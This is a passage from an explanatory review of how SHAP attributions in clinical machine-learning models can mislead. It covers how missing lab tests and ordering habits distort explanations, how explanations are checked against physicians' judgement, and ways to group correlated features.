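Other methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. This removes the obvious spike but not necessarily the error. Chen, Tan and colleagues tried two popular ones: MissForest, which uses random forests, and a method that averages the most similar patients. The missing P/F ratios were probably close to 1,000, but both methods filled in lower values because they are fitted to patients who had the measurement, and those patients had worse lungs. Healthy patients were therefore given ratios from roughly 0 to 800, which mixed them with sick patients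 and lowered the predicted risk for people with genuinely low ratios. This distortion was spread out, so it was harder to see than the dip at 323.

Guillen-Ramirez and colleagues had a similar problem with bilirubin in the Bern study. Its measured and estimated values showed opposite trends in infected and uninfected patients, so the researchers dropped it from the model. If they had kept it, a SHAP plot would have combined two contradictory patterns under one feature name.

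Sim and colleagues compared ways to fill in missing values in the commercial version of their warning system. By default, the system carries the last result forward, or assumes a normal result if there is none.

| Method for filling the gaps | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Normal values (default) | 0.918 |
| Random values near the group's mean | 0.883 |
| MICE, which predicts each value from the others | 0.827 |

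Sim and colleagues suggest that the alternatives did worse because they erased information about which patients had been tested. This fits the results with the random values, where the average risk score rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100 for patients who stayed well but hardly changed for those who deteriorated. However, the system was trained with normal values in the gaps, and they changed the filling method only afterwards. Any unfamiliar method might have hurt its performance, so the drop in performance probably overstates how much the missingness itself contributes.

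The other common choice is to drop patients with missing results, which can change an explanation even more. In *Mission imputable*, Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predicted which COVID-19 patients in MIMIC-IV would need intensive care. Of the 3,337 patients, 1,059 (32%) did. Only 317 patients had results for all 28 tests. Staff had tested them thoroughly because they were very ill, and 281 of them (89%) needed intensive care.

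On the complete records, a random forest reached an AUROC of 0.99, and SHAP ranked carbon dioxide pressure and several inflammation markers highest. When Saha Roy and colleagues kept all patients and imputed the missing values, the best AUROCs were about 0.90, and the top features were blood acidity, oxygen pressure, carbon dioxide pressure and a broader set of inflammation markers. They conclude that imputation revealed signs of respiratory failure that were obscured in the smaller group.

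The ranking may have changed because the larger group is more representative, or because the model could detect who had a blood gas test. All three of the leading measurements come from this test, which doctors mostly order for patients who have trouble breathing. If the filled-in values looked different from real ones, the model could have used them to identify who had the test. The inputs included no "measured" flags, so the SHAP chart can't separate the two explanations.

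### Testing patterns in a model built to ignore them

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) tried to limit these signals from the start. They trained a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within about two years.

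They used only 39 routine measurements and averaged repeats from the same day, since same-day repeats often reflect an acute concern. A separate model estimated every missing value, and the inputs marked all values as present, whether measured or estimated. The network's inputs therefore showed the days on which a patient had blood taken, but had no flag for which tests the laboratory had run.

Two control analyses tested how much the remaining pattern mattered:

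| Model or test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.734 |
| Model with only the number and time span of measurements | 0.649 |
| Full model with the tests swapped between inputs | 0.57 |

Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend on which test gave which value, not on test ordering. The last row supports the first claim, since swapping the inputs removed most of the performance without changing the overall amount of testing. Some of that loss may come from feeding the network implausible data, such as a sodium value in place of haemoglobin.

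The evidence doesn't fully support the second half. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model with only counts and time span achieved almost two-thirds of the full model's gain over guessing (0.149 of 0.234). This means a sizeable part of what looks like physiology could come from either source. But because the two sources overlap, as with the billing model, we can't conclude that two-thirds of the full model's predictions rest on testing patterns.

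A sodium result in a routine panel usually means that someone ordered the panel, not that anyone suspected a sodium problem. Suspicion therefore has more to do with whether the panel was ordered than with any single test in it. When doctors order a test individually, as they do with lactate in many hospitals, the presence of a result is a much more specific sign of what they suspected.

### Why these attributions fail to transfer

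A signal that comes from ordering habits holds only where staff order tests in the same way. The 4 am pattern would weaken in a hospital that drew everyone's blood before the morning round. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data.

Bundled tests are a common reason for such differences. In MIMIC-II, Chen, Tan and colleagues could predict whether a patient's sodium was missing with an AUROC of 0.99, mainly from whether bilirubin was also missing. US hospitals often order either a basic panel, which includes sodium, or a comprehensive one, which adds bilirubin, so a bilirubin result guarantees a sodium result but not the reverse. A model can use a bilirubin result as a sign that a doctor chose the larger panel, but this stops working where the panels differ.

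Suppose the lactate model moves to a second hospital with identical patients, where the blood panel automatically includes lactate. The 700 patients who would have gone untested now all have a result, which we assume is 1.8 or lower. The training data included no patients this healthy with a measured lactate, so the model gives them a risk of 10% instead of 2%. The average prediction rises from 7% to 12.6%, although the patients are no sicker, and the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.72.

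The attributions change as well. In the same model, a lactate of 1.2 has a SHAP value of +3 at the first hospital and −2.6 when the second hospital's patients are the background sample. Mean absolute SHAP for lactate falls from 7.0 to 4.7 points. A researcher who compared the two charts might look for a biological difference between the populations, even though the only difference is a setting in the ordering software.

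Recording habits can cause the same failure. In an older pneumonia dataset, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, probably because it was normal, and the missing values were coded as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125. The additive model assigned its lowest risk to a heart rate of zero and a raised risk to the whole normal range, where it had no data. At a hospital that records every heart rate, this model would assign a raised risk to patients whose heart rate is normal.

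The ten Japanese hospitals that grouped their liver tests differently also differed in which patients went untested. Komamine and colleagues found that, at one hospital, patients who had been in hospital had about six times the odds of lacking a triglyceride result, after adjustment for other factors. They found no clear association at another. A missing triglyceride result therefore suggests a recent hospital stay at the first site but is little evidence of one at the second.

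The cancer study offers some indirect evidence that a model performs better on outside data when it cannot see which values are missing. Removing the module that filled in missing values barely changed the typical AUROC on patients from the original hospital, but lowered it by 0.021 on MIMIC-IV and by 0.015 on a US myeloma registry. This would be expected if the network learned local testing patterns without the module, though better estimates of the missing values could also explain it. Lübberstedt and colleagues link the model's weaker performance on outside data to differences in patients and in how hospitals code diagnoses, and say they cannot separate the two with their data.

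Testing patterns can differ within a single hospital too. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022), Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted first-day laboratory orders for 36,296 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. Patients who later died had more orders. Women, Black patients and people with public insurance had fewer than others, although the variety of tests was similar. The data can't show whether this difference reflects medical need or unequal care. Either way, a high count may not mean the same level of clinical concern in every group, and an attribution to "number of tests" may partly reflect the patient's sex, race or insurance.

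### Credit spread over time

The examples so far have one row per patient. A model that takes a sequence as input may have a separate input for each variable in each hour, so 20 variables over 24 hours produce 480 SHAP values. SHAP divides a variable's attribution across the hours according to how the model uses repeated entries.

Suppose a laboratory measures a high creatinine at 6 am, and the software carries it forward every hour until noon, producing seven identical entries from one blood sample. Two linear models each add 7 points of risk for this value. The first uses only the latest entry, so marginal SHAP gives all 7 points to noon, although the blood was taken at 6 am. The second averages the entries, so each hour gets 1 point. The SHAP values add up to 7 for both models, but a heat map by hour would suggest that the first responded to a sudden event and the second to a persistent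 one.

Attributions are more confusing when a model uses the change between two test results. If it subtracts the 6 am creatinine value from the noon value, a patient whose creatinine is high but stable gets a positive attribution at noon and an equal negative one at 6 am. The two cancel because the prediction doesn't depend on creatinine's level, but a chart of them seems to show that high creatinine was protective at 6 am and harmful at noon.

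In other models, an event's effect depends on its position in the sequence. Ordinary SHAP keeps the order of events fixed, so its value for a late glucose test combines the effect of the test with the effect of its late position. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for separating the two. It hides some events, as SHAP does, but also shuffles the sequence. For each event and each position, it calculates the average change in the prediction when the event is visible there.

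Two scores summarise the results. Value importance is an event's average effect across all positions, and position importance is the slope of a straight line fitted to those effects. If a glucose test adds 0 points of risk as the first of three events, 2 as the second and 4 as the third, its value importance is 2 and its position importance is 2 points per step. A drug that adds 4 points in any position has a value importance of 4 and a position importance of 0. Ordinary SHAP could give the test and the drug similar scores if both came late in the sequence.

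An exact calculation would have to cover every subset and every order. Ten events have 3.6 million possible orders, so the method uses sampling.

Hill and colleagues tested it on models that predicted death or a stay of at least three days from sequences of tests, infusions and drugs in MIMIC-III and eICU. For 200 patients per model, they moved the events with the highest position importance earlier or later, depending on the sign of the score. This generally raised the model's confidence in its original prediction. When they moved events according to scores from KernelSHAP and other existing methods, confidence stayed the same or fell. This comparison is a little unfair, since the other methods are not designed to show where an event should go.

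Another test checked whether the events with the highest value importance were enough to reproduce a prediction after shuffling. OrdShap came first on all four health record models, but often narrowly. When only the top events were kept, it scored 0.862 for deaths in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.855 for KernelSHAP. The shuffling also favours OrdShap because it averages over shuffled sequences.

In one example, the model predicted that a patient would stay for under three days. KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score, but OrdShap traced most of the test's importance to its position in the record, where a later position pointed to a longer stay. OrdShap also showed that potassium chloride, a treatment for low potassium, itself pointed strongly to a short stay, and that KernelSHAP had given it a lower score because it came late.

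Hill and colleagues find this plausible, because low potassium is usually a minor problem and a bedside glucose test is too common to be very informative by itself. But position importance doesn't explain why lateness matters. A late glucose test may mean that the patient is still unwell, or only that the ward checks everyone's glucose each evening. Position also differs from time, since the tenth event may come after two hours in one patient and twenty in another.

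Shuffling also creates sequences that could not happen, such as a drug for low potassium being given before the test that found it. The model has to extrapolate to these sequences, as it does to the hybrid patients in marginal SHAP. Hill and colleagues describe an extension that keeps some events in a fixed order. The value scores also add up to the average prediction over the shuffled sequences minus the baseline, rather than the prediction for the patient's real sequence minus the baseline. These two predictions can differ considerably for the patient above, because reordering the same events often changed the model's prediction from a short stay to a long one.

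## What clinical studies found when they checked explanations against medical knowledge

Papers that publish a SHAP chart often say that its top features make medical sense. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real patient, so medical knowledge is the obvious standard to check them against. Many studies skip this check, and those that make it nearly always report that the explanation agreed with medical knowledge.

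*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 papers that explained models of heart disease, most often with SHAP. Some papers made more than one kind of check, so the counts add up to more than 213.

| How the paper checked its explanations | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 92 | 43% |
| Comparison with published findings | 79 | 37% |
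| Statistical test or other numerical measure | 27 | 13% |
| Opinion of clinicians | 23 | 11% |

Of the 121 papers that checked their explanations in some way, only one had an explanation that contradicted earlier findings. In that study, a neural network used electrocardiograms to recognise inherited long QT syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder. The explanation highlighted the QRS complex, a part of the trace that nobody had reported as the main sign of this condition.

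Comparing explanations with the medical literature can't separate good ones from bad ones, because almost all of them pass. Salih and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Researchers choose which papers to cite, and may favour those that agree with their results. Also, a condition such as heart failure has so many established risk factors that two quite different rankings of features can both match earlier research.

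Explanations did nearly as well when checked against clinicians' opinions. In the 23 papers that asked for these opinions, the explanation fully matched the experts' expectations in 11 and partly matched them in 12. Most of these papers did not report how many experts took part, and four relied on a single person. The best-documented panel had 13 medical experts with an average of 16 years' experience. They assessed SHAP explanations for a model of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

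Some specialties check explanations with doctors more often than others. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 193 studies, 104 (53%) relied mainly on feedback from doctors. That may be because a radiologist can see at once whether a heat map covers the tumour, whereas a doctor can't tell by looking at a patient how much creatinine contributes to the risk. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that tests with people are much rarer across explainable AI as a whole.

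### Four mortality models that disagree about fever

One of the most detailed comparisons of explanations with medical knowledge found serious mismatches. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) trained four models on the eICU database to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. About 10% of the patients died. The models used nearly the same inputs as APACHE IV, an established severity score that had an AUROC of 0.860 on the same patients.

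Two of the four models were tree ensembles, a random forest and a boosted model called AdaBoost. The other two were logistic regression and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent among patients with the same outcome.

The SHAP rankings looked reassuring. Three of the four models had the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, as their most important feature. Age was important in all four, and temperature was among the top twelve in each. But the models used some of these features in different directions:

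| Model | AUROC | High temperature | Low white blood cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Lowers predicted risk | Raises it |
| AdaBoost | 0.863 | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | Raises it | Raises it very slightly |

In the first three models, temperatures above about 36°C lowered the predicted risk and lower temperatures raised it. Only naive Bayes, the least accurate of the four, showed the pattern a doctor would expect. Temperatures between about 35.5°C and 38°C slightly lowered its predicted risk, and temperatures outside that range raised it.

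One patient had a temperature of 40.6°C. In both the random forest and the logistic regression, this was the second strongest factor in favour of survival. In naive Bayes, it was the strongest factor in favour of death. The patient survived. With a cut-off of 50%, the logistic regression predicted this correctly and naive Bayes did not, even though only naive Bayes treated fever sensibly. One patient is little evidence of which model is better, but the case shows that a prediction can be wrong even when its attribution is plausible.

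The naive Bayes curve may also be weak evidence that the model learned how temperature relates to risk. The usual version for continuous features fits one bell curve to the survivors' temperatures and another to those of patients who died. If temperatures vary more among the patients who died, the formula raises the predicted risk at both extremes, whatever the true risk of a high fever. The model's prediction for a second patient rested almost entirely on bilirubin, which Stenwig and colleagues consider far too little information to judge someone's condition.

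### Is the fever result a mistake?

Logistic regression fits a straight line in log-odds, so it can't represent a risk that rises at both low and high values of an input. In the following made-up example, a hospital's model is an ordinary linear regression with temperature as the only input, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Temperature | Patients | Actual risk | Predicted risk | SHAP value |
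|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 150 | 20% | 14.8% | +4.8 points |
| 37°C | 700 | 8% | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| 39°C | 140 | 8% | 5.2% | −4.7 |
| 41°C | 10 | 20% | 0.4% | −9.5 |

There are 15 times as many patients at 35°C as at 41°C, so the cold patients largely determine the slope. The line keeps falling through a range with hardly any data, and at 41°C the predicted risk is almost 20 points too low. The SHAP value of −9.5 is still an exact account of how the model reached its prediction. A better explanation method would not help, because the error is in the model. The hospital would need a model that can fit a curve.

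This can't fully explain the result in Stenwig and colleagues' data, because their random forest also linked fever to survival, and a random forest can fit a curve. The association may be real, because sick patients who can't mount a fever may be in more danger than those who can. *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in Taiwan. Children who needed intensive care within 24 hours had a median peak temperature of 37.6°C, compared with 38.4°C for those who never needed it.

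The way the researchers built the temperature feature could also contribute. They kept only the value furthest from a normal reference in the first 24 hours, so if a patient's temperature went both up and down, the data include only one of the two extremes. Doctors also cool some patients on purpose, for example after a cardiac arrest, and these patients often die for reasons unrelated to their temperature. The researchers replaced missing values with the average of the training patients, which hides anything a missing measurement might have indicated.

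Some of the differences between the models might come from SHAP itself. Stenwig and colleagues assumed correlated features when they explained the logistic regression, which suggests they used conditional SHAP, and they used other methods for the other models. Conditional SHAP can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution, as the two-test example showed. But temperature had the same direction in the trees, which were explained with a different SHAP method, so this probably isn't the main cause.

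Stenwig and colleagues do not compare the death rate of patients above 40°C with that of patients at 37°C, which would largely settle the matter. They attributed the mismatches to a combination of the algorithms, the choice of feature values and the preparation of the data, and left the causes for later work. They trained only one model of each type, so some of the differences might change with retraining.

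In *Interpreting ML models from electronic health records* (2019), La Cava and colleagues had earlier found that importance measures disagreed with each other. They predicted several patient outcomes from health records with three types of model, and compared feature scores from simple statistical tests, logistic regression coefficients and permutation importance, among others. The scores correlated poorly even where the models predicted about equally well. Permutation importance for random forests and boosted trees gave the most consistent results, and these matched the clinical interpretation most often. This favours permutation importance, but the measure that best matches clinicians' expectations may not best describe the model.

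### Comparing SHAP with physicians' rankings

Stenwig and colleagues compared their models with general medical theory. In their childhood pneumonia study, Liu, Cheng and colleagues took the stricter approach of asking doctors to rate the features themselves. They used 8,464 hospital admissions, of which 13.8% led to intensive care or death within 24 hours, and their random forest had an AUROC of 0.987. Three specialists in children's infectious diseases, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience, scored each feature's importance on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the scores and compared them with the SHAP ranking.

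| Rank | SHAP | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest pulse rate | Immunodeficiency |
| 2 | Peak temperature | Lowest oxygen saturation |
| 3 | Age | Solid tumour |
| 4 | Lowest diastolic blood pressure | Respiratory disease |
| 5 | Cardiovascular disease | Cardiovascular disease |

Only three features appeared in both top-ten lists: lowest systolic blood pressure, cardiovascular disease and neuropsychological disease. Liu, Cheng and colleagues give no statistic for the agreement, but they present the overlap as support for the model and write that clinical reasoning could explain the model's feature list.

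An overlap of three features out of ten is close to what chance would produce. The model had up to 41 features. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 41 share 2.4 features on average, and they share three or more 46% of the time. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence that the physicians' list and the model's list agree beyond chance.

Some of the disagreement between the doctors and SHAP may come from the question the doctors were asked. A doctor who rates immunodeficiency as very important is probably thinking of a child who has it. Mean absolute SHAP averages over all the children, so it gives low scores to rare conditions and rarely used drugs. Asking the doctors how much each feature matters across the whole ward would have made the comparison fairer, though they would have found that difficult to answer.

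Liu, Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation for the model's low score for immunodeficiency. Doctors may treat these children so early and thoroughly that fewer need intensive care, much as they did for pneumonia patients with asthma. If so, the score is accurate for this hospital, but it would be unsafe to use it to decide who needs attention.

The disagreement is also more surprising because, apart from deaths, the model predicted a decision that doctors make, whether to move a child to intensive care. A good model of that decision would presumably resemble the reasons doctors give for it. Perhaps doctors decide on different grounds from those they name when asked. Pulse and blood pressure may also carry the same information as the diagnoses, so that SHAP attributed the importance to them instead.

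*Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model* (Chi, Moghadas-Dastjerdi and colleagues, 2023), a second Taiwanese study, found much closer agreement. It used insurance records of 168,693 people who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. A neural network predicted death within 30 days, and the researchers used a version of DeepSHAP to explain how diagnosis codes affected its predictions. Eight physicians reviewed the records of 402 randomly chosen patients, with two physicians rating each visit from 1 (high probability of death within 30 days) to 4 (very low). If their ratings differed by more than one point, two of the researchers made the final decision. The physicians did not know the model's results or the patients' outcomes.

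Chi and colleagues scored each diagnosis by how much more often it appeared in high-risk records than in low-risk ones, once with the physicians' ratings and once with the SHAP values.

| Diagnosis | Score from physicians' ratings | Score from SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Acute respiratory failure | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Pneumonia | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Sepsis | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Shock | 19.8 | 32.3 |
| Acute kidney injury | 9.4 | 13.9 |

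The scores are differences in percentage points. The top five were the same with SHAP and with the physicians' ratings, except that pneumonia and sepsis were in a different order. Urinary tract infection ranked sixth with SHAP but 365th with the physicians' ratings.

Chi and colleagues conclude that these patients' other illnesses made the analysis misleading. Of the patients with a urinary tract infection, 23% also had pneumonia, 19% had respiratory failure and 12% had sepsis.

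The scoring method could produce such a result even if both the network and SHAP were faultless. It classifies whole records as high or low and then counts the diagnoses in them. If a record is in the high group because of respiratory failure, a urinary tract infection in the same record counts too, even with a SHAP value of zero. The infection's sixth place therefore doesn't show that SHAP attributed any importance to the infection itself. This doesn't explain why the two ranks were so far apart, because the physicians' scores came from the same kind of counting. Counting also raises the scores of common diagnoses. Chi and colleagues point out that cardiac arrest should predict death better than any other diagnosis, yet it scored below pneumonia because few records list it.

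The study's design is better than most because the physicians gave their judgements before seeing any explanation. Seeing the explanation first can incline doctors to find it sensible. In Tajgardoon (2019), for instance, physicians reviewed explanations of individual predictions, and their agreement on these explanations was good. But it is easier to agree with an explanation than to arrive at the same one independently.

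### Do better models have more plausible explanations?

Stenwig and colleagues found the most plausible fever curve in their least accurate model, but a master's thesis reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, Dingle (2023) used data from the first 48 hours of about 21,000 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III to train seven models to predict death. Four experts reviewed the feature importances and found that the two models Dingle ranked highest prioritized the features one would expect in a clinical setting. The other models gave too little weight to low Glasgow Coma Scale scores, which intensive care doctors rely on to judge a patient's risk of death.

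The link with performance is weaker than this suggests. One of the two favoured models was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and the other was a convolutional network with an extra processing step. Dingle calculated the scores after turning each prediction into a yes or no, so they depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, these two models did come first and second. With a cut-off chosen to suit each model, the scores were nearly equal, and a simpler network that the experts criticised came second:

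| Model | Score with its own cut-off | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.760 | As expected |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.755 | Lacked focus on low coma scores |
| Convolutional network with extra step | 0.749 | As expected |
| Standard neural network | 0.747 | Lacked focus on low coma scores |
| Random forest | 0.747 | Lacked focus on low coma scores |
| Logistic regression | 0.741 | Lacked focus on low coma scores |

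The seventh model, a support vector machine, scored only 0.536, and the experts had the same criticism of it.

The explanations also came from different methods. Dingle used SHAP for the neural networks, coefficients for the logistic regression and the support vector machine, and built-in importance scores for the forest. An expert who preferred the LSTM's chart to the logistic regression's may have been reacting to the explanation method rather than the model. The four experts' task was to confirm that the results were valid and to point out anything that did not fit their experience. Dingle gives no measure of how much they agreed with each other.

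The thesis then tested the explanations without doctors, by retraining models on only the features with the highest importance. For the better models, the top 1% to 5% of features gave an AUROC within 0.02 of the full set. This shows that these features carry most of the useful information. Dingle concludes that they are the ones that matter to the models' decisions, but a retrained model may use them differently from the original.

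### What a plausible explanation proves

A doctor who approves a SHAP chart is judging both whether the chart describes the model correctly and whether the model describes patients correctly. In the fever example, the chart correctly describes a linear regression that is wrong about patients. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can describe the model itself incorrectly. For example, it ranked two features in opposite orders for trees with identical predictions.

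If both go wrong, the result may look fine. For example, the marginal SHAP values for Frye and colleagues' adjusted income model no longer showed any reliance on sex, so an auditor who looked only at the chart would have found the adjusted model more acceptable than the original.

A chart can also look plausible because it names the right feature, even though the model uses that feature for the wrong reason. Any doctor would expect lactate to predict death, for example. But in the made-up hospital that measured it in only some patients, half of lactate's mean absolute SHAP value came from patients who never had the test, and the chart's label doesn't show this.

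Doctors can approve of a SHAP ranking that partly repeats the outcome. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained models on 233 patients to classify whose diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. SHAP gave the most credit to weight regain, body mass index before and after surgery, and weight before surgery. HbA1c also contributed, though it measures long-term blood sugar and so overlaps with the outcome. Five clinicians rated the explanations on seven items, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. The highest score was for how well the leading features fitted clinical experience.

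But an HbA1c below 6.5% is part of the definition of remission, and the hospital recorded weight regain at the same time as the outcome. When Algeffari and colleagues removed the features measured alongside the outcome or closely tied to it, the AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.760. They call some of the leading features "quasi-tautological" and describe the clinicians' answers as hypothetical willingness, not evidence of benefit.

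The study's example of a single patient is more troubling. The patient had an HbA1c of 5.5% and took no diabetes tablets, so they appear to meet the study's definition of remission. Yet the paper reports a predicted remission probability of only 24%, against a baseline of 38.5%. It attributes the low figure to poor eating habits, weight regain and "persisting hyperglycemia", although 5.5% is well below the 6.5% limit.

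The chart may show the probability of *not* being in remission, because its baseline is close to 36.9%, the share of patients who were not in remission, rather than the 63.1% who were. If so, the model was right about this patient, and the paper's account has every sign reversed. Either way, the researchers found a sensible medical explanation for an attribution that made no sense as they described it. Doctors know so many mechanisms that they can explain almost any attribution, whether it raises or lowers the prediction.

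Approval from such a check is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all models are sound, and that doctors approve 95% of the explanations from sound models and 85% of those from faulty ones. An approval then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 53%, while a rejection lowers it to 25%. The real approval rate for faulty models may well be high, given only one contradiction in 121 cardiology papers. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) seems right to call clinical validation valuable but indirect.

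Rejections are therefore more informative, but they don't show what is wrong. A surprising attribution can have several causes, and the studies in this section offer a candidate for most of them:

- The association may be real, as it may be for fever and survival in intensive care.
- Treatment may have changed the outcome, as it may have done for children with immunodeficiency.
- The data may contain an artefact, such as a fill value that stands for a test nobody ordered.
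- The model may be unable to fit the true pattern, as with a straight line through temperatures.
- The explanation method, or a later step such as Chi and colleagues' scoring of diagnoses, may have introduced the oddity.

Deleting the feature because it looks wrong would be a mistake in the first case and might only hide the problem in the second. The right response depends on the cause, which readers can't determine from the chart alone. For the long QT syndrome network, the literature can't settle the matter either, because if the QRS complex really is informative, researchers who compared the explanation with earlier findings would mistake a discovery for an error.

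Medical knowledge is also not independent of the records. Doctors learned which patients are at risk partly from patients like those in the records, and their decisions shaped the data. A model trained mainly on doctors' orders will tend to give weight to the same factors doctors do, so that overlap isn't evidence that the model could detect something they had missed.

### Accepting advice and making better decisions

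Asking doctors whether they like an explanation doesn't show whether it helps them treat patients, which is what a hospital ultimately wants to know. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews by Röber, Goedhart and Birbil in which clinicians preferred feature-importance scores to other kinds of explanation because they could read them at a glance. The clinicians also warned that this simplicity can be deceptive, and doubted that a complicated case reduces to a sum of separate factors. In Algeffari and colleagues' study, an endocrinologist worried that doctors without training in data science would mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

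*FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for AI in medical imaging, proposes a more direct test in which doctors do the same clinical task with the AI tool, once with explanations and once without. Hur and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 63 surgeons and physicians six written cases and asked how much blood to prepare before an operation. The doctors answered, saw a model's recommendation, and answered again. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a SHAP plot, and a third saw both plus an explanation in clinical terms.

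The researchers measured acceptance by how far the doctors moved towards the recommendation. For example, a doctor who planned for two units of blood and changed to five after the model recommended six would score 0.75, for moving three-quarters of the way. The average score was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and the clinical explanation. Trust and satisfaction were also highest in the group that received both SHAP and the clinical explanation.

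SHAP made doctors more willing to follow the advice, and a few sentences of clinical language increased their willingness by about as much again. But the acceptance score doesn't measure whether the advice is good. Greater acceptance helps patients only if the model is usually right when the doctor is wrong. If the patient in the example needed only two units, an explanation that encouraged the doctor to give five would have done harm.

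In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and others from models with a deliberate bias, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

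| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and the explanations did little to prevent this. Jabbour and colleagues estimate a 2.3-point difference between the last two rows, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

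A biased model might be easier to catch with SHAP values than with heat maps, because SHAP values are attached to named features. If a pneumonia prediction had a large bar labelled "age", the doctor would at least know which feature to question, while a heat map only marks a region of the image. But this would work only for faults that the labels reveal. A bar labelled "lactate" would look normal to a doctor even if the model was responding to the fact that nobody had ordered the test.

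## Methods for making attributions more reliable

Doctors can rarely tell from a finished SHAP chart whether it is misleading, so researchers have to apply most remedies earlier, when they choose the model, compute the attributions and report them.

### One value for a group of tests

The simplest way to handle correlated tests is to report one SHAP value for the whole group, such as all kidney tests. In the example of three models that use two nearly identical tests, marginal SHAP gave the tests values of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 4 and −2 for the same patient. Each pair adds up to 2, so the group's value is the same whichever of the three models training produces.

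To turn such values into a global ranking, researchers can add the signed values within each patient, then take the absolute value and average over patients. Or they can compute mean absolute SHAP for each feature and add the results. For the patient above, taking absolute values first gives 2, 2 and 6. The table shows the averages over all patients, assuming the test values follow a normal distribution.

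| Coefficients | Signed values added first | Absolute values taken first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 2 and −1 | 0.83 | 2.39 |

Health record studies differ in whether they combine the SHAP values of related features before or after taking absolute values. *Predictive Value of Early Autism Detection Models Based on Electronic Health Record* takes absolute values first, then adds them up within groups such as diagnoses, laboratory measurements and medications. *Predictive Attributes for Developing Long COVID* used German primary care data with a separate column for each of several thousand practices, and first combined the SHAP values of these columns within each patient to get one effect for "practice".

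Whether absolute or signed values are combined first can change how a paper ranks groups of variables. *Social and Environmental Determinants Show Greater Predictive Attribution than Health Behaviours* (Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Uribe-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) used a Chilean survey of 12,070 people to predict how many chronic conditions a person had, after removing the effect of age. When absolute values were combined first, 36 variables on health behaviours received 12.0% of the total attribution, and five on violence and discrimination received 4.7%. In a re-run of the same analysis that combined signed values first, health behaviours fell to 7.7% and violence and discrimination rose to 8.3%.

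Adding signed values before taking the absolute value also has a weakness. It can cancel unrelated effects, so grouping works best for features that measure nearly the same thing. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, a study of 1,961 people in Mexico, age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.301 and sex 0.186. These add up to 0.487, but the grouped value was 0.317 because age and sex pushed the prediction in opposite directions for many people. Age and sex measure different things, so this cancellation hides real effects. Similarly, an "all medications" group could score close to zero even if two drugs in it had large, opposite effects on the same patients' predictions.

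### The group as a single player

Researchers can also group related features before computing attributions, so that the Shapley formula treats all the kidney tests, for example, as one player. The group's attribution can differ from the sum of the individual tests' SHAP values.

Grouping related features can change their total SHAP attribution. Suppose a model adds 12 points of risk only if creatinine, urea and age are all high. All three are high in a patient, and none is high in the baseline patient. If the features are treated separately, each gets 4 points, so the two kidney tests get 8 in total and age gets 4. If the kidney tests are treated as one feature, they get 6 points together and age gets 6. For marginal SHAP, the totals are the same either way when no interaction in the model involves more than two features.

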